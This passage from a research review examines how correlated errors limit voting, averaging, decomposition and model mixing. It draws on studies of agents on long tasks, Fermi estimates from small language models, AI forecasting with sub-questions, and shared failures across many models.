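Khanal and colleagues may mean something else, since they attribute the correlation to an agent's tendency to persist in a wrong tool call or hypothesis. If every step must be right, persistence doesn't affect the chance of complete success, because the task fails at the first mistake. But many real tasks allow an agent to notice and repair a mistake. Persistence does harm in these tasks by preventing repair, so the relevant quantity is the rate of repair. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 10% of tasks succeeds 99% of the time if it repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, and 93% of the time if it repairs three in ten.

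Their evidence comes from 23,392 attempts by 10 open models at 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 50.5% on those that take half an hour to two hours, and was 52.1% on longer ones. To test for correlation, they treat a task in the half-hour to two-hour group as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so if its errors were independent, it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the tasks in that group. It completed only 22.2%.

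Qwen3 30B is not typical, however. The same calculation gives too low a prediction for eight of the ten models. It predicts that Mistral Small 3.2 would complete about 30% of these tasks, but it completed 62.6%. For DeepSeek V3, the prediction is 74% and the actual figure is 84.8%. Some of the other differences are well within the margin of error. The result also depends on treating a long task as equivalent to four short ones, which is hard to justify when a long task can take a person much more than four times as long as a short one.

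Khanal and colleagues also report that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts at short tasks ended before it completed the first part, compared with 25% of its attempts at the longest tasks. They see this as a sign of correlation between steps, but it could equally mean that longer tasks have harder first parts.

Results from the benchmark τ-bench show how correlation can make complete success more common. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt, and succeeded on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, all eight would have succeeded only 0.61⁸, or 1.9%, of the time. Evidently some tasks were consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. These were repeated attempts at one task rather than different steps of a long one, but correlation has the same effect in both cases because every attempt or step must succeed.

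The paper's main practical advice is to divide long tasks into short ones. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one short piece. If a task is split into four pieces that fail independently and aren't checked, the chance of completing all four is 74%, lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task.

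Splitting would be worthwhile if the agent could vote on each piece, as MAKER does. Voting with k = 3 would raise the accuracy of each piece from 92.9% to 99.96%, according to the voting formula, and all four would succeed 99.8% of the time. This assumes the system can tell when two answers match, and that the model has the same 7.1% chance of failing on every piece. If the model fails almost every time on 7.1% of the pieces, as the τ-bench results suggest may happen, voting will hardly help.

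## Fermi questions put to fifteen small language models

Voting doesn't help with a step that a model gets wrong nearly every time, and small language models often fail this way on Fermi questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models. When a model was badly wrong, asking it again usually produced much the same error. In a separate test, answers were considerably worse when models listed the factors of an estimate and a program multiplied them.

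The 15 models have 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 11 have fewer than 15 billion. All have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The questions come from realFP, a collection introduced in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar et al., 2021). The answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, but half lie between about 60 and 40,000,000. Most models answered each question about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated the main analyses on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and on 15 questions written for *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran et al., 2025) about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a container.

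The models did poorly on realFP. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions, and wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

### The error that all answers to a question share

Suppose the true answer to a question is 1,000, and a model answers 50,000, then 100,000, then 200,000. The errors are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 orders of magnitude. Their average, 2.0, is common to all three answers, and the remainders are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Averaging the answers on a logarithmic scale cancels the remainders but gives 100,000, which is still 100 times too high.

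In the median model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, the common part of the error accounted for 90.6% of the error variance across all questions. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from such a model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

They also averaged the answers of real teams, each made up of copies of one model, and compared each team's error with that of a single copy. The table gives medians over the models, except in the last column, which gives a range. That column shows how much a team of thirty would reduce the error if each answer were as far off as before but equally likely to be too high or too low.

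| Question set | Share of variance common to all answers | Thirty answers are worth | Reduction in error, real teams | Reduction if answers were unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.7% | 74–79% |
| Science Olympiad | 0.887 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 57–76% |
| Containers | 0.763 | 1.3 | 2.1% | 81–85% |

The largest reduction for any model on realFP was 5.4%. These percentages are reductions in the average size of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, with any error above five counted as five. An effective number of 1.1 would reduce the root mean squared error by about 5%. The choice of measure therefore matters a little, but by either measure a team of thirty is hardly better than one copy.

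The copies' answers to any given question are independent. The correlation between two copies' remainders was between −0.010 and 0.032 for every model, and real teams were almost exactly as accurate as artificial ones that Fortuna and Bertalanič assembled by drawing answers to the same question at random. The correlation of 0.906 appears only across questions, so making the copies more independent can't help, and they would have to become less biased on each question.

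### The pull towards a million

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line to each model's errors, plotted against the logarithm of the true answer. For the median model, the error was zero at about two million (10^6.3). With each tenfold increase in the true answer, the ratio of the estimate to the true answer fell by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude, depending on the model. A model with zero error at two million and a middling slope of 0.37 would overestimate a quantity of 100 by a factor of about 40 and underestimate a quantity of 10 billion by a factor of about 23.

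This pull towards the middle explains only 17% of the variance of the common part in the median model, and at most 29% in any model. Most of the shared error is therefore specific to the question. The pull may also be weaker in more accurate models. On the Science Olympiad questions, the two most accurate models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B, showed almost none.

Some pull towards the middle is sensible for an estimator that knows little about a question. The models' estimates are closer to the middle than the true answers are, but stretching them away from it would make them worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line that predicts the true answer from a model's estimate, and its slope was below one, so the best linear correction moves the estimates closer together. The estimates are already further from the middle than the models' knowledge justifies.

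### Errors that different models share

Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from one model. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Mixing models helped more than adding copies of the same model. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams made of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. On these questions, replacing a weak model with a better one helped more than mixing models.

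The correlations don't show why the models err together. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, or some questions may be ambiguous in a way that misleads them all. The answer key may also be wrong, which would look the same as a misconception that every model shares.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gives example questions from the Science Olympiad, including how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives 10¹³, but the correct number is closer to 4 × 10¹⁴, since Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres. A model that estimated both areas perfectly would therefore appear to be wrong by a factor of 40.

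Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for wrong answer keys in realFP by finding questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions. Four of these have an answer that can be checked, and the models were right on all four. Removing the flagged questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong keys of this kind are not its main cause. The search would miss a wrong key on a question where the models disagree.

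### Making the factors determine the answer

The results so far concern repeated answers to a whole question. They are also relevant to decomposition, because one of the two prompts in the main experiment told the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, give each a round value and multiply them. The other, earlier prompt asked only for a best estimate with step-by-step reasoning.

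Six models answered the same questions under both prompts. The prompt that asked for factors reduced their average error from 2.53 to 2.34 orders of magnitude (about 8%), a much larger reduction than a team of thirty achieved. Nearly all of the gain came from three of the weaker models (Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral 7B). The improvement in the other three was small enough to be due to chance. The prompt that asked for factors also warned against dropping a factor of ten and told the model to aim for the right order of magnitude, so the gain may not be due to the factors.

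A stronger reason not to count this as a success for decomposition is that both prompts required the model to write its final number before its reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič had also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model that followed the format therefore gave its number before writing down any factors, so its answer was close to a direct estimate with a calculation attached.

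In a further test, on a pool of five models, a program computed each answer from the model's factors, which the model had to write on one line as numbers joined by multiplication and division signs. Compared with the usual prompt, this raised the error of teams of three by 0.54 orders of magnitude, which makes a typical error ratio 3.5 times larger. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. About 7% of the responses contained no usable answer, usually because the program couldn't combine the factors.

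Fortuna and Bertalanič hoped that a calculator would help, since small models often make arithmetic errors of a factor of ten, but it did not. They argue that correct arithmetic is no use when the model has chosen the wrong factors, and that a product of several wrong factors can be much further off than "one wrong intuition". People who split the question about Argentine immigrants into parts had a similar problem.

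This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because nobody scored the factors. A model can leave out a factor, give it the wrong value, or multiply where it should divide, and each mistake has a different remedy. Multiplying by a factor of 1,000 instead of dividing by it would, on its own, make an answer a million times too high.

The format may also have partly contributed to the poor results. The model had to write all the factors on one line before explaining what they were, so it had to plan the whole calculation without writing any of it down. A person who had to fill in the numbers for the piano-tuner calculation before deciding what each one stood for would probably do badly too. The experiment is good evidence against using small models this way, but weaker evidence against letting a model reason through a decomposition.

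### Lower correlation and worse answers

Listing factors lowered the correlation, meaning the share of the variance common to all answers to a question, from 0.56 to 0.19. (The starting value is below 0.906 because the pool mixes five models.) The correlation fell mainly because the answers to each question became much more scattered, with their variance rising from 4.0 to 10.6 squared orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn against treating a low correlation as a sign of useful diversity, because any change that makes answers erratic will lower it.

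The scatter suggests that the extra error arose because the models chose different factors or gave them unstable values. A single misconception that affected every model's factors in the same way would have moved the answers together. Errors within a single answer could still be correlated, because a model that overestimated all its factors on one attempt and underestimated them all on the next would also produce scattered answers.

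The pull towards the middle could also cause shared error within an answer. The models overestimated small quantities, and factors are often small numbers, such as the number of cups of coffee a person drinks in a day, so a model might overestimate several factors in the same answer. However, the models made these overestimates on questions about whole quantities, and they may know everyday factors much better. The almanac experiments also left open whether people's estimates of factors are pulled towards the middle.

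### Reference values and templates

Giving the models correct values made their estimates worse, which suggests that wrong values were not the main problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič put a list of reference values at the start of the factor-listing prompt, including the populations of the world and the United States, the density of water, the number of seconds in a year, and the weight of an average person. With the list, the error rose by another 0.28 orders of magnitude, and 70.8% of answers were wrong by more than a factor of 100.

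A possible reason for the result is that the models got the same list of correct facts for every question, and the prompt told them to use its values when applicable. A model given the world's population may build its calculation around that number even when the question is about one town. Looking up the values each question needs would be a better test, and Fortuna and Bertalanič say that this remains to be done.

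They also tried to improve the factor lists by assigning each agent its own system of units or its own strategy, such as starting from a national total and scaling down. Both changes increased the error on average, though not significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In a milder intervention, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the five agents in a team different templates for solving the problem, but no calculator. This reduced the team's error by 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%. The p-value is 0.022 on its own but 0.089 after correction for the six comparisons in this group of tests, so the reduction may well be due to chance. The result also lost significance when they combined the answers by median instead of average.

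Even if the gain is real, it may have come from agents that didn't decompose the question, because the comparison covers all five templates together and only three of them split the question into parts. Of those three, one used the usual chain of factors, another had the agent write an equation with the right units and then fill in the values, and the third had it label each quantity as known or bounded, or else do without it. Of the other two, one asked for a lower and an upper bound and took the middle, and the other compared the target with a single familiar quantity and included the instruction "Do not enumerate sub-factors".

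### Debate, temperature and recalibration

Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, Fortuna and Bertalanič twice showed each agent its teammates' answers and asked it to revise its own. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error the agents shared stayed the same. The final answers were 2.1% more accurate than a single agent's and took fifteen times as much compute. Agents that revised their work without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much, so the small benefit seems to come from revising rather than from discussion.

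In these later rounds, a faulty parser misread some numbers in scientific notation, so an agent received a wrong version of a teammate's answer in 22.5% of the teams made from one model. Leaving out those teams didn't change the result for realFP. The fault was more common in teams of different models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate in those teams.

Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the spread of the answers more than fourfold but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. The extra spread added to the part of the error that averaging removes.

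Correcting the models with known answers to other questions helped a little more. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction for each model on nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. With the correction, a team of thirty had an error 4.3% lower than a single agent's, compared with 1.5% lower without it. The correction removed each model's general tendency to answer too high. It had almost no effect on the question-specific part of the error, because two questions that get the same estimate from a model get the same correction, even if one estimate is too high and the other too low.

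Epstein and colleagues found a similar limit to what models can report about their own errors. They asked several small commercial models for ranges that should contain the answer to a Science Olympiad question 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer about as often as its 99% ranges, at 63% and 64%. Epstein and colleagues could correct the stated uncertainty by using questions with known answers to widen the ranges, but this left the estimate in the middle of each range unchanged.

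### When averaging the same model's answers does help

Chuang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about repeated answers. They asked ten models each container question 30 times, took the median, and compared it with the single answer each model gives at temperature zero. They measured error as the distance from the truth divided by the truth, so an answer twice the truth has an error of 1. The table shows averages over the 15 questions for some of the models.

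| Model | Single answer | Median of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The measure exaggerates the gains, which look enormous for every model except GPT-4. It caps the error of an underestimate at 1 but sets no limit for overestimates, so one wild answer can dominate the average. Suppose a model's estimates are 50% too high on 14 questions and 401 times the true value on the fifteenth. Its average error is 27. If the median corrects only the wild answer, to 50% too high, the average falls to 0.5, a reduction of 98%. Measured in orders of magnitude, the average error would fall by about half.

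Answering "zero" to every question would score 1 on this measure, the same score GPT-4 got with 30 answers. GPT-4's answers were evidently consistent enough that taking their median removed little error. The median also did not improve GPT-4's results on two other sets of questions, one about events in 2024 and the other about each US state's vote in that year's presidential election.

Fortuna and Bertalanič asked their own models the container questions and found that averaging thirty answers reduced error, measured in orders of magnitude, by a median of 2.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the reduction was 21.7%. Its answers to these questions shared only 19% of their error variance, so thirty of them were equivalent to about 4.5 independent answers. Both studies fit the account that averaging helps when a model's answers to one question are widely scattered, as they often were for Chuang and colleagues'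 weaker models, and does little when the model keeps giving roughly the same wrong answer. Fifteen questions are too few to show how common each case is.

### One wrong answer, factor by factor

Chuang and colleagues print one answer that shows what scoring the factors could reveal. The question was how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, and the correct answer is 62. Mixtral 8x7B estimated the cup's volume at 3,843.88 cubic inches and a marble's at 0.05236, divided the first by the second, and answered 73,384.

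A US cup holds 14.4 cubic inches, so the model's figure is 266 times too high. If a standard marble is five-eighths of an inch across, its volume is 0.128 cubic inches, and the model's figure is 2.4 times too low. This raises the answer further because the marble's volume is the divisor. The model also did not account for the gaps between marbles, which adds a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the three factors gives the full error, about 1,180.

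All three mistakes pushed the answer up, but they don't seem to come from one misconception. Someone with a mistaken idea of how big things are would probably overestimate both the marble and the cup, and the two errors would partly cancel. Here a single absurd value caused nearly all the error, and the median of the model's 30 answers, 81, was quite close to the correct answer.

Scoring only the final answer can understate or overstate how well a model split the question. Kalyan and colleagues describe a model that split a question correctly but gave the factors such poor values that its answer was wrong by more than three orders of magnitude. On another question, the same model got very close to the true answer even though its split was meaningless.

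### Tests on stronger models

Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't test the leading commercial models or any model with extended reasoning, and they limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for long calculations. Their results can't show whether leading commercial or extended-reasoning models share errors to the same extent, or whether those models' estimates would also get worse if a program multiplied their factors.

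Stronger models make smaller errors. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a benchmark project's web page, reports scores for an unnamed frontier model that showed its reasoning on all 557 questions in the realFP test set. The model's median score corresponds to an error of about a factor of six. Among the 15 smaller models, the median error ranged from about a factor of nine for the best, gpt-oss-20b, to about a factor of 760 for the worst, Llama 3.1 8B.

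The frontier model scored 0.61 out of 1 on questions whose reference solutions had one or two steps and 0.60 on those with five or more. If each step added a large error, longer solutions should have led to lower scores. However, the model may have solved the questions in a different way, and only 49 questions had five or more steps. Scores varied more with the size of the answer, averaging 0.67 for quantities between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 for those above a billion and 0.39 for those below 1. This would fit a pull towards middling estimates, but extreme quantities could also be harder to estimate.

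The page's figures are only a rough indication because it doesn't identify the model and reports one answer per question. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, according to the page.

Reasoning models can still be far off on unfamiliar quantities. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. A typical estimate was about as good as the average of five people or companies picked at random from the relevant group. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did better than such a sample on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of those about jobs. Renda and colleagues asked for each statistic as a whole, so they didn't test whether splitting it up would have helped.

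The most direct test would use questions with a known value for every factor. Sentinel (2026) has published a small set of 29 such questions, with checked solutions. One is how much of the Grand Canyon a year's production of concrete would fill, and its solution uses world cement production, the amount of cement in a cubic metre of concrete, and the canyon's volume. A researcher could ask separate fresh copies of a model for one factor each, and another copy for all three in one answer, to see whether estimating the factors together makes their errors more correlated.

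## Forecasting with sub-questions and with different models

Fresh copies of a model can't correct a false belief that the model learned in training. Researching each part separately might correct it by bringing in outside evidence, and a different model might not have the same belief. In tests on forecasts of real events, researching the parts separately seems to help a little. Changing models helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

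### Researching each sub-question separately

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions and later checks the outcomes. It produced 1,499 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a certain eye drug by the end of the year. On a random 500 of these, they tested whether sub-questions improve a forecast:

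1. An agent split the question into three to five sub-questions. Its instructions asked for sub-questions that differed from each other, had uncertain answers and made sense on their own, because whoever answered them wouldn't know the main question.
2. GPT-5 researched each sub-question on the web and gave a probability.
3. Gemini 3 Pro read these probabilities, the research behind them and GPT-5's earlier research on the main question, and made the final forecast.

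For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also made a forecast from the earlier research alone, so the sub-questions supplemented a direct forecast. The prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to use the sub-forecasts if they helped but not to rely on them too much, and no formula combined them, so one bad sub-forecast would not necessarily have spoiled the answer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always answering 29%, the share of these events that happened, scores about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.141 without sub-questions and 0.132 with them.

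This improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although Bosse and colleagues call it significant in their abstract. When they resampled the 500 questions many times, the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples, and even a one-sided test usually requires 95%.

The timing also favoured the sub-questions. GPT-5 researched most of them two days after the main questions, and a few later still. Even two days could matter, because the improvement was small, a reduction of 4.5 in total squared error over the 500 questions. Those questions had 71 days left to run. If their outcomes had become known at an even rate, about 14 would have been known within two days, and knowing 14 typical outcomes would have removed about 2.0 from the total, nearly half the gain. That estimate is probably too high, since most of the answers were no, and often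 nobody can be sure of a no until the deadline passes. But news can also improve a forecast without settling the question.

The sub-questions also added three to five rounds of research. A fairer comparison would have spent the same effort on the main question on the same day.

All of the gain came from better calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, and a measure of how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The second measure got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. It would probably have improved if research on the parts had turned up important facts.

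An easier method may also improve calibration. On the full set of questions, each model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. The sub-questions may simply have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts. As with conditioning, a researcher could check whether direct forecasts score as well after a simple downward adjustment.

The experiment can't show whether the errors in the parts were correlated, because Bosse and colleagues scored only the final forecasts. Hiding the main question from GPT-5 should have kept an opinion about that question from influencing every answer. But GPT-5 answered all the parts, so a more general misconception could still have affected several of them. For example, Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within three months. A model that doesn't know this will be too optimistic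 about every sub-question that involves such a plan.

Separate answers also leave out how the events depend on each other. Suppose an airline has a 20% chance of running short of cash and a 20% chance of losing its lenders' support. The chance that both happen could be anything from 0 to 20%, and the final forecaster has to judge where in that range it falls.

### Whether a model knows what its forecast depends on

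Researching the parts of a question helps only if they cover what determines the outcome. Suppose an agent splits the question of whether an airline will go bankrupt into questions about its cash, debts and passenger numbers. If the outcome depends on what happens to a rival, the forecast may be wrong even if all three answers are accurate.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the important considerations in advance. They define a crux as a sub-question on which separate runs of a forecaster disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They first asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any forecasts. Then they had a model compare finished forecasts in pairs and list the factual questions on which the two disagreed.

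The forecasts covered 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 runs each, and 59 games in the US college basketball tournament, with nine runs each. The forecasters made them in February and March 2026, before the outcomes. The model that predicted the cruxes read the same scouting reports as the forecasters for the basketball games, but saw only the question for the Metaculus events, where the forecasters could search the web.

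Reber and colleagues took 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those about the same fact, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they repeated the count after randomly shuffling the cruxes between the two lists.

| Forecasts | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

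A result below the baseline means that the predicted cruxes differ systematically from the real disagreements, not that the model would have done better by guessing. If both lists were random samples from one pool of cruxes, they would overlap about as much as the shuffled lists do. For instance, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but one of the actual disagreements was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

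Some of the difference is a matter of detail. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points. For the Metaculus events, the predicting model also lacked information. It predicted that a forecast about Frontier Airlines would depend on cash, debts and demand for air travel, but some runs also had information about the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and gave it different weights.

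This suggests making a forecast before splitting the question. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the baseline for basketball (18.8%, compared with 25.1%) and about matched it for Metaculus. With several finished forecasts, the points where the runs disagree could become the sub-questions.

However, comparing runs can't reveal a misconception that all of them share, because a belief common to every run isn't a crux by this definition. If all 30 forecasts assume that Frontier has enough cash, comparing them won't reveal that assumption, even if it is false and the whole forecast depends on it.

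Reber and colleagues also didn't measure how much a missed crux would have changed the forecast. They mention CruxBench, a benchmark that comes closer to this by scoring a crux on how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model on it scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a time at random. Most models in their own experiments were small, such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, so larger models might predict their cruxes better.

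### Different models with the same wrong answers

Giving part of an estimate to another model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, HELM, which covers 71 models, and one hosted by Hugging Face, which covers 349. When two models in HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

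When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate overall. In HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. According to the paper's regression, this rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points and a shared developer adds nearly 7.

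Models with different brand names are not necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may not come from shared misconceptions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes, as with the Fermi questions, and they raise measured agreement more for accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, where both models give the true answer, and that the models agree on a third of the questions they really both get wrong. If both are marked wrong on 30% of all questions, they agree on 40% of those, but if both are marked wrong on only 6%, they agree on 67%.

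Shared errors also make one model less useful for checking another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because wrong answers that matched the grading model's own counted as correct.

Bosse and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked the outcomes of their questions. They used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro and consulted Claude Opus 4.5 only when the copies disagreed. Opus voided five questions, whereas the Gemini copies alone would have voided none. But Opus couldn't catch a mistake on which all three copies agreed. In a sample of 100 questions, a human expert found three that should have been void, and the system had caught only one of them.

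The newest models that Kim and colleagues name date from 2024, so their figures may not describe current models.

### Correlated errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between three models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet each gave a probability for 568 Metaculus questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error was the probability minus the outcome. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean only to 0.78.

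By the effective-number formula, three forecasts with this correlation are worth 1.2 independent ones, though the paper gives about 1.3. Spiro compares this correlation with values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. At those values, three people's forecasts would be worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because all three errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each says 50%, give or take a random 10 percentage points. They share no misconception, but every toss makes both wrong by about 50 points in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The errors of human forecasters on Metaculus would also include the shared outcomes, and a fair comparison would calculate their correlations on the same 568 questions.

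The Metaculus community's combined forecast allows a rough correction for unpredictable error. Its Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If all of the community's error is treated as unpredictable and removed from the models' errors, the remaining errors have a correlation of about 0.5. That would still be high, but three forecasts would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

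All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, much as the newer models did in the experiment with sub-questions. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of bias, which compounds when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose an event requires three unrelated conditions, each with a true chance of 50%, so that the correct answer is 12.5%. If each model judges one condition and overestimates it by its average bias, the product is 23%. If Claude, the least biased, judges all three, the product is 19%, so dividing the conditions among the models would do worse than giving them all to Claude.

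Asking people may not solve the problem, since models may have learned some of their biases from human writing. On questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the models' average biases on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the Metaculus community. On technology questions, both groups' forecasts were too high by an average of 25 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because there were only five topics and the correlation on later questions was −0.28.

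### Questions that every model gets wrong

Combining models does not help on a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens among 67 models available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer one of two sets of four questions:

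| Question | Wrong in set A | Wrong in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | Z |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | X |

In both sets, each model gets two questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. But in set A at least one model is right on every question, while in set B all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

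Pairwise correlations make joint failure look rarer than it is in practice, though they could in principle make it look more common. This happens because nearly all models get the same few questions wrong. Suppose all models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and each independently gets 20% of the rest wrong. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of questions, and 67 models still fail together on 5%.

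A standard statistical model does not reproduce this floor, because its predicted rate of joint failure keeps falling towards zero as the number of AI models grows. In the statistical model, difficulty follows a smooth bell curve, each AI model has its own random variation around it, and the pairwise correlations set the strength of the shared part.

Chen fitted this statistical model to 330 mathematics questions. It predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of the questions, but they did so on 5.2%, 2.5 times as many (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of AI models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for pairs but became steadily worse as the group grew. The table gives the measured rates of joint failure.

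| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1) |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (at most about 3) |
| Graduate science, without the options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0) |

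These rates are based on very few failures. On the first set, the statistical model predicts about 7 joint failures, but there were 17. If ten of those came from mistakes in the answer key or grading, the excess would disappear. For programming, Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader, but describes no similar check for mathematics.

The multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks because a lucky guess counts as a success, even though nobody could tell which guess to trust. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about three in ten million. When the models answered the science questions without options, joint failures appeared, at a rate that varied from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how strictly a panel of models graded the answers.

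Even when at least one model is right, someone has to identify it. The best single model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, while a perfect choice among all 67 models for each question would have scored 94.8%. Chen tried four methods of choosing a model for each question, using 15 models and an easier set of questions. The best method achieved only 9% of the possible gain. Another method had GPT-5 mini choose, and it sent every question to the strongest model.

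Majority votes among three models often did worse than the best of the three. On a hard set of questions, they scored 10 percentage points lower on average, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were similarly accurate, mixing three of them beat taking three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, but the gain on mathematics was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. On Fermi questions, too, no mixture of small models was significantly better than copies of the best one.

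Chen excluded models designed for extended reasoning from the main pool. Such models might solve some of the questions that defeated all the others.

### What a change of model can do for different parts

These comparisons between models all concern answers to the same question, but the accuracy of a decomposed estimate depends on how errors in different parts are related. Two models might make nearly identical errors on every part even if the errors in different parts were unrelated. Those errors would then cancel well without mixing models.

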